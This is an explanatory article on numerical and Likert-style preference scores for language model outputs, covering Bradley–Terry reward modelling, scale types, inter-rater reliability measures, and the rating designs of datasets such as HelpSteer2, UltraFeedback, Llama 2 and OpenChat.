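# Numerical and Likert-style preference scores for language model outputs: continuous and discrete scales

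## What is a preference score, and what kinds are there?

A preference score is a number that records how good a judge considers a language model's output to be, or how much better than another output. The judge may be a person or another language model, and sometimes a developer sets the number in advance by a rule. Researchers use these scores to compare models and to train them, most prominently in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences among answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single number, its reward. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher rewards.

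Preferences matter most where nobody can check an answer against a key. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, gives the example of a request that he sent to two chatbots in February 2025: "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish." One poem, call it A, is in tidy rhymed couplets. The other, B, has looser lines and a joke about the three-second memory of goldfish. Suppose a rater likes A somewhat more. There are several ways to write that down:

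- With a bare choice, the rater records only "A".
- With a rating of each poem on a scale from 1 to 5, the rater might record 4 for A and 3 for B.
- With a graded comparison, the rater picks one level from a list that runs from "A much better" (1) through a tie (3) to "B much better" (5), and here would record 2.

Each of these records loses different information. The bare choice is the same whether the rater found A superb and B unreadable or could hardly tell them apart. The graded comparison separates those two cases, but it can't record that the rater thinks both poems are bad. Similarly, Lambert says that in training data the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Ratings record how good the rater thinks each poem is, but if both poems get a 4, the ratings don't show which one the rater prefers, if either. A 2 also means a poor poem when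 it is a rating, but a modest lead for A when it is a graded comparison.

The designer of a graded comparison decides whether to allow ties. Anthropic's researchers used eight levels in early work. A scale with an even number of levels has no midpoint, so the rater must favor one output.

### From choices to rewards

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to people's choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every answer has a positive strength *p*, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths:

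$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, judges should pick A three times in four. Since a neural network's output can be negative, developers write each strength as $p = e^{r}$, where *r* is the reward. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function. So the probability of preferring A is the logistic function of the reward gap, the reward of A minus the reward of B. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%.

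Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower.

This formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. The constant could also differ between prompts without changing the loss, because the two answers in a comparison share a prompt. The training comparisons alone therefore don't establish that an answer with a reward of 5 on one prompt is better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another.

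The loss also requires only the rater's choice between the two outputs. Developers commonly discard the degree of preference in a graded comparison before training, although some have modified the loss to use it. Without the degree, the size of the reward gap depends on how often raters choose each output. If 75 out of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. This gap does not measure the strength of preference that a rating of "A much better" expresses. If all 100 raters preferred A only slightly, the formula would still give a very large gap.

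Some patterns of choice don't fit any set of rewards. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, then A would need a higher reward than B, B a higher reward than C, and C a higher reward than A, which is impossible. Lambert lists such cycles as one way real preferences violate the theory, along with drift over time and sensitivity to how the question is framed. He still regards the Bradley–Terry form as an approximation that often works well.

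### Continuous and discrete scores

*A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct classification of preference scores. It divides feedback into relations between outputs, such as comparisons and rankings, and properties of a single output. Jiang and colleagues write that relations are easier to collect but carry less information. Numerical scores count as properties, and the survey splits these scores into two groups.

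Continuous scores are usually either constants assigned by hand or values obtained from a model. For example, Lee and colleagues use the probabilities that a language model gives to particular answer tokens (the word-pieces in which such models write) as preference scores. Discrete scores usually follow a Likert scale, a short set of numbered descriptions of different degrees of preference. Köpf and colleagues had people give each response several such scores for different aspects of quality, and Cui and colleagues had a commercial language model do similar work at scale.

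The survey by Jiang and colleagues is inconsistent about where two-valued scores belong. It classes hand-set constants as continuous scores, including those used by OpenChat, which take only two values. OpenChat's developers reasoned that people prefer GPT-4's answers to those of its weaker predecessor, GPT-3.5, so they gave GPT-4's answers a higher constant. Yet the survey treats binary labels, such as "harmless" or "not harmless", as a special case of discrete scores.

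| Score | Values it can take | Where it comes from | Class in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant per source, as in OpenChat | Two | A developer's rule | Continuous |
| Token probability | Any number from 0 to 1 | A model's output probabilities | Continuous |
| Binary label | Two | A rater's yes or no | Discrete, as a special case |
| Rating with described levels | One per level | A person or a language model | Discrete |

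"Continuous" can mean at least three things. It can describe the number type, since a constant such as 0.3 is a real number, whereas a level is normally an integer. It can describe the response format, meaning that the rater could give any value in a range. This is the sense that matters for questions about how raters behave. It can also describe the source, as a loose label for any score that did not come from a list of written levels. The survey's grouping makes sense for number type and perhaps for source, but not for response format, because nobody gave a response when OpenChat's developers fixed their constants.

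A scale's numeric range is separate from whether it is continuous or discrete. A slider from 0 to 5 that accepts 3.27 is continuous despite its narrow range, while a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100 is discrete. Relabeling five levels as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 widens the range but adds no information. Fractions in a dataset don't prove that raters could give fractions, because the scores may be averages. The average of three ratings on a five-level scale can take thirteen values, most of them not whole numbers.

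The survey's heading for numerical scores, "properties within each output", is also a little too narrow. Jiang and colleagues say that numerical scores can include the degree levels that Touvron and colleagues attached to pairs of answers for Meta's Llama 2 models. Each of those levels describes a pair of answers rather than a single output.

### Ordinal scales, interval scales and Likert's method

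Scales also differ in what the size of a score means. The usual vocabulary for this comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what they express. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning, so any change that preserves order is allowed. His example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, so the only allowed changes are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is such a change. On either scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10 because the zero point is a convention.

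Ratings of text with levels such as "poor", "okay" and "good" look ordinal, because the levels have an order but nothing in the words makes the steps between them equal. Which of two answers has the higher mean rating can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. If one answer gets ratings of 3 and 3 on a five-point scale, and another gets 1 and 4, the first has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the top two levels are renumbered from 4 and 5 to 9 and 10, which keeps their order, the means become 3 and 5, and the second answer has the higher one. Stevens concluded that means computed on an ordinal scale are in error to the extent that its steps are unequal, but he did not want to ban them, since they often lead to useful results in practice.

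A preference score can be both continuous and ordinal, because "continuous" describes which values can occur and "ordinal" describes what they mean. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists the values that evaluators of language models commonly collect as nominal (categories without an order), ordinal and continuous, and places Likert ratings among the ordinal ones. But someone moving a slider, which gives continuous values, may treat the stretch from 80 to 90 as a much bigger improvement than the stretch from 40 to 50. Their scores would then show the order of the outputs but not how far apart they are in quality.

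Bradley–Terry rewards are unusual among preference scores because equal gaps mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, as long as the formula fits people's choices. Raising a response's reward by 1 always multiplies the odds that it is preferred by about 2.7, so the rewards form an interval scale. The unit is also fixed, because doubling every reward would change the predictions. A response with a predicted 73% chance of being preferred would then have an 88% chance.

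Statisticians have never fully accepted Stevens's scheme. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that it dominated the methods of social statistics for almost fifty years while its users did not answer the original criticisms. It seems safest to treat "ordinal" as a warning about particular conclusions, such as the reversed means above, rather than a rule about which calculations are allowed.

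The meaning of "Likert scale" has also changed. Rensis Likert published his technique for measuring attitudes in 1932. *The Likert-Type Scale*, by Arnold, McCroskey and Prichard, describes it as "the method of summated ratings". Respondents rate their agreement with each of many statements, and the score is the sum of their ratings. With twenty statements scored from 1 to 5, the total can take 81 values, from 20 to 100, and an odd reading of one statement has little effect. In work on language models, the name usually refers to a single question with a handful of levels, so there is no sum to dilute an odd reading. Lambert also uses it for graded comparisons of two answers, as a survey tool "repurposed for pairwise preference". Likert's total describes the respondent, whereas a rating of a model's output is meant to describe the output. "Likert-style" is therefore a more accurate term for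 these short lists of levels.

### Reliability, calibration and the intraclass correlation

Reliability is how far repeated or independent scorings of the same items agree. Calibration is how closely a score's value matches the quantity it is meant to measure, such as how often people prefer the output. A score can have one without the other. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3 label pairs of sentences twenty times according to whether one sentence follows from the other. On the items where all five human labellers had agreed, the model's repeated labels matched one another almost perfectly, at 0.97 on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect, but agreement between its majority label and the human label was only 0.83. This task was classification, not preference scoring, but repeated scoring would also fail to expose a systematic error in preference scores, because the same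 error would recur each time.

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a 2026 plan for a review of methods in health, psychology and education, uses "agreement" only for identical scores. It defines "reliability" as how well scores distinguish between items, measured as the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. For example, if a judge gave every poem a 4 each time it rated them, its scores would agree perfectly but wouldn't distinguish between the poems.

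The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is based on that share and has a maximum of 1. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, such as one rater always scoring a point higher, while the absolute-agreement version counts that difference as error. Ordinary (Pearson) correlation is less strict than both because it also ignores differences in how widely raters spread their scores. The following invented scores, for four answers each, show the effect, using the standard two-way ICC formulas for a single rater's scores.

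| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Correlation | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.47 |

In the top row, the raters' scores correlate perfectly but always differ by one point. The difference is the same in the middle row, but absolute agreement drops from 0.77 to 0.40 because the answers' scores are closer together, so the raters' difference makes up more of the total variation. ICCs are therefore hard to compare across sets of answers that vary by different amounts. In the bottom row, Rater 2's scores are all double Rater 1's, which doesn't affect the correlation.

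Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing the different versions of the coefficient side by side. If the values are nearly equal, there is no systematic difference between raters, whereas a consistency value higher than the absolute agreement value shows that there is one. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains, for ratings of photographs, that whether this difference matters depends on how the scores are used. A constant difference between raters is acceptable if the scores are only used to rank the faces, but not if they are used to select every face above a set score.

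The same holds for the answers in the top row. Both raters rank them in the same order, so either one would supply the same chosen and rejected answers to a reward model. But a developer who keeps every answer that scores at least 4 would keep one answer using Rater 1's scores and two using Rater 2's. At most one of the two raters can be calibrated to any given quantity. If Rater 1 scores only the third answer and Rater 2 scores only the second, both answers get a 3, so the data don't show the preference that the raters share.

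## How do written levels become scores?

Before a rater can give an answer 4 out of 5, a developer has to decide which attribute to rate, how many levels to offer, what words describe each level, whether the rater may stay neutral, and what number each level gets. Five projects from 2022 to 2024 made these decisions very differently.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's models and choose between two possible responses at each turn. For Meta, Touvron and colleagues used a similar method to collect over a million comparisons, which they describe in *Llama 2* (2023). OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, collected ratings as well as rankings. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, count 461,292 ratings of 161,443 messages. (Jiang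 and colleagues' survey cites this work under the name of Köpf.)

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 instead of human raters to score about 256,000 responses from 17 models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 human annotators in the United States, and its final dataset has two rated responses to each of 10,681 prompts. The annotators also compared the two responses, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later released those comparisons.

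| Design | Who rates | What they rate | Levels | Wording | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers | Two responses in a chat | 8 | Strength of preference for either response | None kept, only "chosen" and "rejected" |
| Llama 2 | Human annotators | Two responses | A choice, then 4 degrees | "Significantly better", "better", "slightly better", "negligibly better / unsure" | None for the rater |
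| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | One message, several attributes | 5 | Names for the two ends only | Five points |
| UltraFeedback, aspects | GPT-4 | One response, four aspects | 5 | A description for every level | 1 to 5 |
| UltraFeedback, overall | GPT-4 | One response | 10 | "Worst" and "best" at the ends | 1 to 10 |
| HelpSteer2 | Paid annotators | One response, five attributes | 5 | Annotation guidelines | 0 to 4 |
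| HelpSteer2-Preference | The same annotators | Two responses | 6, plus "Neither response is valid" | "Slightly better", "better" or "much better", for either response | −3 to 3 without 0, plus −100 |

Llama 2's annotators choose between two responses and rate their preference by one of four degrees, which gives eight possible records, as many as Anthropic's scale. The same number can stand for different levels in different datasets. For example, a 4 is the top level in HelpSteer2 but the second-highest in UltraFeedback.

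### Attributes and level descriptions

Some of these attributes don't measure quality. OpenAssistant's volunteers rated messages on a scale from "Serious" to "Humorous", and a serious answer to a tax question is no worse for being serious. HelpSteer2's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the final data, verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), so it describes a response but is a poor guide to how good it is. Correctness correlates with helpfulness at 0.94, so rating it separately adds little information.

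UltraFeedback's four aspects are instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues split quality into these aspects to make the task less ambiguous, then averaged the four ratings with equal weight into one preference score. A response with a 1 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else therefore scores 4, the same as a response with 4 on every aspect.

OpenAssistant's guidelines explain what "quality" means (mainly factual accuracy and helpfulness) but name only the ends of the scale. Nothing tells a volunteer what separates the second point from the third, so two volunteers with the same opinion of a message may well choose different points. UltraFeedback's prompt describes every level. For instruction following, the levels are roughly these:

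- 1, "Irrelevant": the response doesn't match the request.
- 2, "Partial Focus": it deals with one aspect, poorly.
- 3, "Partial Compliance": it meets the goal or the restrictions and neglects the rest, or it recognizes both with "slight deviations".
- 4, "Almost There": it nearly matches, with "minor deviations".
- 5, "Comprehensive Compliance": it meets every requirement.

These descriptions still leave room for judgement. Level 3 covers two quite different faults, and it's hard to say how a slight deviation differs from a minor one.

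In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 applied a criterion that isn't in the written levels. A user asked for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, gave a two-sentence reply recommending the morning or afternoon. GPT-4 rated this reply 3 because it lacked detail. It gave 4 to a longer response, which GPT-4 itself had written, because that response could also have been more detailed, and 5 to two responses that were longer still. The level descriptions refer to goals and restrictions but not to detail, and the user had set no restrictions. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a level's description doesn't always fully explain why a response received that level.

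A rating can also depend on what else the rater has just read. Cui and colleagues put all four responses to an instruction in one prompt so that GPT-4 would apply the same standard to each. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang, Dong and colleagues found in early trials that this made the ratings better reflect the difference between the responses. The drawback is that a 3 may partly mean "worse than the other one", although it is recorded as a judgement of a single response.

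For UltraFeedback's overall score, GPT-4 wrote a critique of one response at a time and ended it with a score from 1 to 10. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the averaged aspect ratings and another on the overall scores. The two did about equally well at predicting human choices on three datasets. On a fourth, made up of web-based question answering, the model trained on aspect ratings predicted 65.2% of the choices and the other 62.0%. They suggest that the four aspects gave a more precise assessment, or that seeing four responses together made GPT-4's scoring more consistent. The two kinds of score also differ in their number of levels and in how fully the prompt describes those levels, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

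### Ties, forced choices and "unsure"

Raters cannot call two acceptable responses equal in any of the three graded comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues left out a tie option to discourage "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look closely at small differences. Their annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless.

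*Llama 2* describes a softer version of the forced choice, in which the annotator has to pick a response but can then use a single label to say that it is "negligibly better" or that they are unsure. This label doesn't distinguish a small difference in quality from uncertainty about which response is better. An annotator might choose it for two nearly identical poems because the difference is clearly tiny, or for two contradictory medical answers because one is clearly much better but they have no idea which.

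Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-step scale and filtered out near-ties afterward. They kept a comparison only if the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference, and they treated all the remaining comparisons as equally strong in the training data.

A forced choice makes sense if people can detect small differences but would rather not make the effort, though it produces noise if the responses are equally good. Cui and colleagues allowed ties when they checked AI judgements against human ones. On pairs of responses to one set of complex instructions, the majority of three human judges called 17.6% of the pairs ties, compared with 8.8% for GPT-4 and 1.4% for Claude 3 Sonnet. On another set of instructions, the gap between people and GPT-4 was much smaller, 19.5% against 17.1%. A tie option may therefore have a different effect when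 a language model replaces the human rater.

Ties can appear in the data even when annotators have no tie option. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues averaged the annotations for each pair and rounded the result to a whole number. The result was 0 in 22% of the samples, although no annotator could have chosen 0. They also removed pairs whose annotations were more than two points apart. Among the remaining pairs, a 0 means that every annotator had a slight preference but they disagreed about which response was better. For example, −1, −1 and 1 have a mean of −0.33, which rounds to 0, whereas a majority vote would have recorded a slight preference for Response 1. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded the samples that rounded to 0 as too uncertain for training.

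The order of the two responses can also affect a comparison. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that the response annotators read last made more of an impression. Randomly swapping the order would distinguish between these explanations.

### One pair of answers under three designs

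The vitamin D question can show what information the designs keep and lose. In the table, Falcon's short reply is Response 1 and GPT-4's fuller reply is Response 2. The top row shows the ratings GPT-4 actually gave for instruction following. The other entries show what a rater with the stated opinion could record.

| Rater's opinion | UltraFeedback ratings | HelpSteer2-Preference | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
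| Response 2 is a little better | 3 and 4 | 1 | Response 2, "slightly better" |
| Response 2 is a little better, but both are poor | 1 and 2 | 1 | Response 2, "slightly better" |
| Response 2 is a little better, but both fit the same level | 4 and 4 | 1 | Response 2, "slightly better" |
| There is no difference | 4 and 4 | −1 or 1 | Either response, "negligibly better / unsure" |
| Both are useless | 1 and 1 | −100 | Either response, "negligibly better / unsure" |

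As with the goldfish poems, the comparisons don't record that both responses were poor, and equal ratings hide small preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that when two HelpSteer2 responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

The lowest degree on Llama 2's scale lets an individual annotator separate "no difference" from "slightly better", which HelpSteer2-Preference does not. But annotators using Llama 2's scale cannot mark both responses as useless, and a reward model trained on such a pair would learn to favor one of them.

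### How far the annotators agreed

HelpSteer2 has the most detailed agreement figures. Wang, Dong and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance. With quadratic weights, the formula is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses that one rater put at level *i* and the other at level *j*. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if each rater used each level just as often but assigned levels without regard to the response. The top of the fraction is the average squared difference between the raters' levels, and the bottom is the average expected by chance. If the top is 0.5 and the bottom is 2, kappa is 0.75. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Squaring makes a disagreement between 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as one between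 0 and 1.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Final data | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The low kappa for coherence can be explained by how little the scores varied, rather than by a badly designed scale. Most responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so even random pairs of ratings would have been close. The standard deviation was 0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that two annotators' ratings were about as close for coherence as for helpfulness. Kappa, like the intraclass correlation, depends on how much the responses vary.

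The rise from 0.465 to 0.791 for helpfulness has several causes. Wang, Dong and colleagues worked with their vendor to clarify the guidelines, including how to rate helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Three people initially rated each response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The team then kept the three ratings that agreed best. The vendor had at least two people review each annotation and removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness ratings were still more than two points apart. Altogether, the dataset excludes about half of all annotations.

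Clearer guidelines can make people agree more, but removing the ratings that disagree also raises kappa, even if nobody's judgement improves. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 for their raw comparison data. Keeping the three most similar annotations and removing pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and then removing the pairs that averaged 0 raised it to 0.878. Because these steps involved no new guidelines or judgements, the higher figures only measure how consistent the remaining data are, and 0.489 is the better guide to how far a new group of annotators would agree on the same task.

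Selection can also change the score. If five annotators record −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 0, and two of the five clearly prefer Response 1. The three most similar annotations are 1, 2 and 2, so the final score is 2, "Response 2 is better". This corrects the score if the other two annotators were careless, but removes a real difference of opinion if they cared about something the other three overlooked.

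The numbers assigned to the levels also affect this filtering. Because the scale skips 0, a slight preference for one response is two points from a slight preference for the other, even though the options are adjacent. Annotations of −1, −1 and 2 have a spread of 3, so the filter removes them. If the six options were numbered from 1 to 6, the same answers would be 3, 3 and 5, and the filter would keep them.

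Agreement figures for the other projects are harder to compare. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of choices in a sample of roughly 320 comparisons. They call this poor, though they suspect the sample was unusually difficult. They had selected crowdworkers for writing varied and sophisticated dialogues rather than for agreement.

Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs as a win, tie or loss. The students agreed with one another on about 56% of the pairs on average. GPT-4 agreed with them on 59.7% and with their majority verdict on 68.6%. The students' 56% is further above chance than Anthropic's 63%, because random answers would agree only a third of the time with three options but half the time with two. As a share of the possible improvement over chance, the students' agreement is 0.34 and Anthropic's is 0.26. All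 of these percentages are for comparisons, so they don't establish how reliable UltraFeedback's ratings from 1 to 5 are.

*Llama 2* gives no overall figure for agreement but notes that it was higher when the responses were more distinct. The accuracy of Meta's helpfulness reward model likewise fell from 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs to 54.7% on "negligibly better / unsure" ones. This is some evidence that the written levels reflect how much better one response is than the other.

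Kilcher and colleagues report no agreement figure for OpenAssistant's ratings. They merged the volunteers' rankings, which were collected separately, using a variant of Tideman's method. This voting rule counts how many people prefer each response to each other response, accepts the strongest results first, and skips any result that would create a cycle. Suppose two volunteers rank three responses A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, and two put A above B, so the merged order is A, B, C. This method uses every ranking, unlike the HelpSteer2 procedure, but the merged order doesn't show how far apart the responses are.

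### What later versions changed

Nvidia revised the design of its HelpSteer datasets in response to such problems. In the original HelpSteer, every prompt had four responses, and a single annotator rated each one. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues required at least three annotators per response because their early tests suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training. They also cut the number of responses per prompt to two to reduce annotators' mental effort. The graded comparisons then recorded small preferences between responses that had received equal ratings.

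HelpSteer2 excluded non-English prompts and prompts containing code because its annotators weren't expected to know languages other than English and lacked programming expertise. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), offers human preference data for diverse tasks and languages.

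## When are scores constants set by hand, and what do the constants do?

For HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, a person or a language model had to read every response. A developer can avoid this work by writing a rule that gives the same score to every response of a certain kind. Jiang and colleagues call such rules feedback from "inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what people prefer. Some rules only produce an order. For example, the developers of ALMoST assumed that larger models write better responses than smaller ones. OpenChat's rule also gives each source of responses a number. (Some developers also set constants by hand inside a reward model's loss, as margins between the chosen and rejected answers.)

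### OpenChat's two constants

*OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The paper assigns a reward of 1 to every GPT-4 conversation and a smaller constant, α, to every GPT-3.5 conversation. Each conversation is also labeled with its source, so the model learns to answer in the manner of either model. After training, every prompt carries the GPT-4 label.

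The rewards enter through a standard objective in reinforcement learning, which trades reward against staying close to a reference:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_c)$$

Here π is the model's distribution over responses *y* to a prompt *x*, and $\pi_c$ is the distribution of responses in the data with source label *c*. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far π departs from $\pi_c$, and β sets the price of departing. To find the best π for one prompt, differentiate with respect to the probability of each response, with a multiplier λ that keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

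$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_c(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

Only *r* and the ratio of probabilities vary between responses, so the logarithm of that ratio must equal *r*/β plus a constant. This gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_c(y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. If β is 1 and two equally common responses have rewards of 1 and 0, their new probabilities are 73% and 27%.

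The model then has to learn to imitate π\*. The training conversations already follow $\pi_c$, so Wang, Cheng and colleagues use ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the text of example answers, but multiply each conversation's log-probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. The weight of a GPT-4 conversation relative to a GPT-3.5 one is therefore

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{e^{\alpha/\beta}} = e^{(1-\alpha)/\beta}$$

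Only the difference between the two rewards, divided by β, affects this ratio:

| Rewards | β | Ratio of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.1 | 1 | 2.46 |
| 101 and 100.1 | 1 | 2.46 |
| 2 and 0.2 | 2 | 2.46 |
| 1 and 0.1 | 0.39 | About 10 |

Wang, Cheng and colleagues don't give values for α or β. Because every conversation from one source has the same weight, they skip the exponential and set the weights directly, at 1 for GPT-4 and 0.1 for GPT-3.5. A GPT-4 conversation therefore counts ten times as much in training as a GPT-3.5 one, which corresponds to a value of about 2.30 for (1 − α)/β. The 0.1 is a weight, not a reward. If it were a reward and β were 1, a GPT-4 conversation would count only 2.46 times as much.

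A weight of 0.1 also roughly balances the two sources. The 6,000 GPT-4 conversations have a total weight of 6,000, and the 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations have a total of 6,400. If conversations from the two sources are about equally long, GPT-4's share of the training signal rises from 9% to 48%.

The derivation doesn't quite justify these weights, though. All conversations with the same label have the same reward, so the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ cancels against *Z*, and π\* is just $\pi_c$. The ideal model would imitate each source under its own label, whatever the constants were. Wang, Cheng and colleagues get unequal weights only because they drop *Z* from the training objective, and keeping it would give every conversation a weight of 1. The weights can still affect the result, because a single network has to learn both sources and errors on GPT-4 conversations count ten times as much. They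 are better understood as a choice about where to concentrate training than as estimates of how much people prefer GPT-4.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues trained versions without the weights, the labels or both to separate the two effects. The figures are average win rates (%) on three benchmarks, where a language model compares each response with one from an older OpenAI model.

| | Equal weights | Weights of 1 and 0.1 |
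|---|---|---|
| No source labels | 52.7 | 60.5 |
| Source labels | 74.0 | 77.3 |

The labels matter much more than the weights. With labels, the weights add 3.3 points, almost all from two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, which has 805 instructions, the gain is only 0.4 points. Without labels, the weights help more, but training on the GPT-4 conversations alone scores higher still, at 64.5, so 0.1 was probably too high a weight for unlabelled GPT-3.5 data. The ablation includes no weight between 0.1 and 1 for labelled data.

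Constants like these need no raters, so they are free of rater error and perfectly repeatable, but they can't record differences in quality within a source. A careless GPT-4 answer counts ten times as much as an excellent one from GPT-3.5. Wang, Cheng and colleagues checked their assumption by having GPT-4 score 128 conversations from each source from 1 to 10, and the GPT-4 conversations scored higher overall. This supports giving GPT-4 the larger constant, although GPT-4 was judging its own work. It doesn't show that the ratio should be ten rather than three or thirty. The researchers acknowledge that judging quality by source may be too simple and that rewards could reflect the quality of each conversation.

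### Constants for edited words

A constant can also apply to part of a response. In *Beyond Imitation*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced FIGA, a method that rewards and penalizes individual tokens. They had ChatGPT revise poor answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, as lightly as possible, using a better reference answer as a guide. An algorithm then found the smallest set of additions, deletions and substitutions that turns each original into its revision.

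Tokens that appear only in the revision get a weight of 1, which raises their probability. Tokens that the revision removed get a penalty of 0.5, which lowers theirs. Unchanged tokens get 0. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{new tokens}} \log \pi(y_t) \;+\; 0.5 \sum_{\text{removed tokens}} \log \pi(y_t)$$

where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability the model gives to a token after the text before it. Suppose the original is "Take vitamin D at night" and the revision is "Take vitamin D with breakfast", with each word as one token. Training makes "with" and "breakfast" more likely and "at" and "night" less likely, and ignores the first three words.

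The penalty term has no lower limit, since the logarithm of a probability falls without end as the probability approaches 0. Guo and colleagues therefore penalize a removed token only if its negative log-probability is below 0.6, which means that the model gave it a probability above about 55%. This cutoff turned out to matter more than the constants:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 | 34.9 |
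| No penalty for removed tokens | 34.2 |
| Weight of 0.3 for unchanged tokens | 33.0 |
| Reward-model scores in place of the constants | 33.4 |
| Penalty for all removed tokens, without the cutoff | 28.1 |

The average combines seven measures on different scales, so small differences mean little. The penalty changes the average by 0.7 points, all of it from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Changes in the other six measures roughly cancel out.

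More surprisingly, the constants did better than reward-model scores, which could vary with the quality of each response. Guo and colleagues attribute this to errors in the reward model, especially on text unlike its training data. They also tried weights from 0.7 to 1.3, based on ChatGPT's ratings of how much each token affected quality. Without a penalty term, this scored 31.4, against 34.2 for the constants. But ChatGPT also changed which tokens received weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of graded weights.

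FIGA still depends on a reward model to choose its data. Guo and colleagues kept an example only if the original answer scored below 1, the reference scored above 3, and the gap between them was more than 3.5. They chose these thresholds based on the distribution of scores. Without this filter, the average fell to 32.1.

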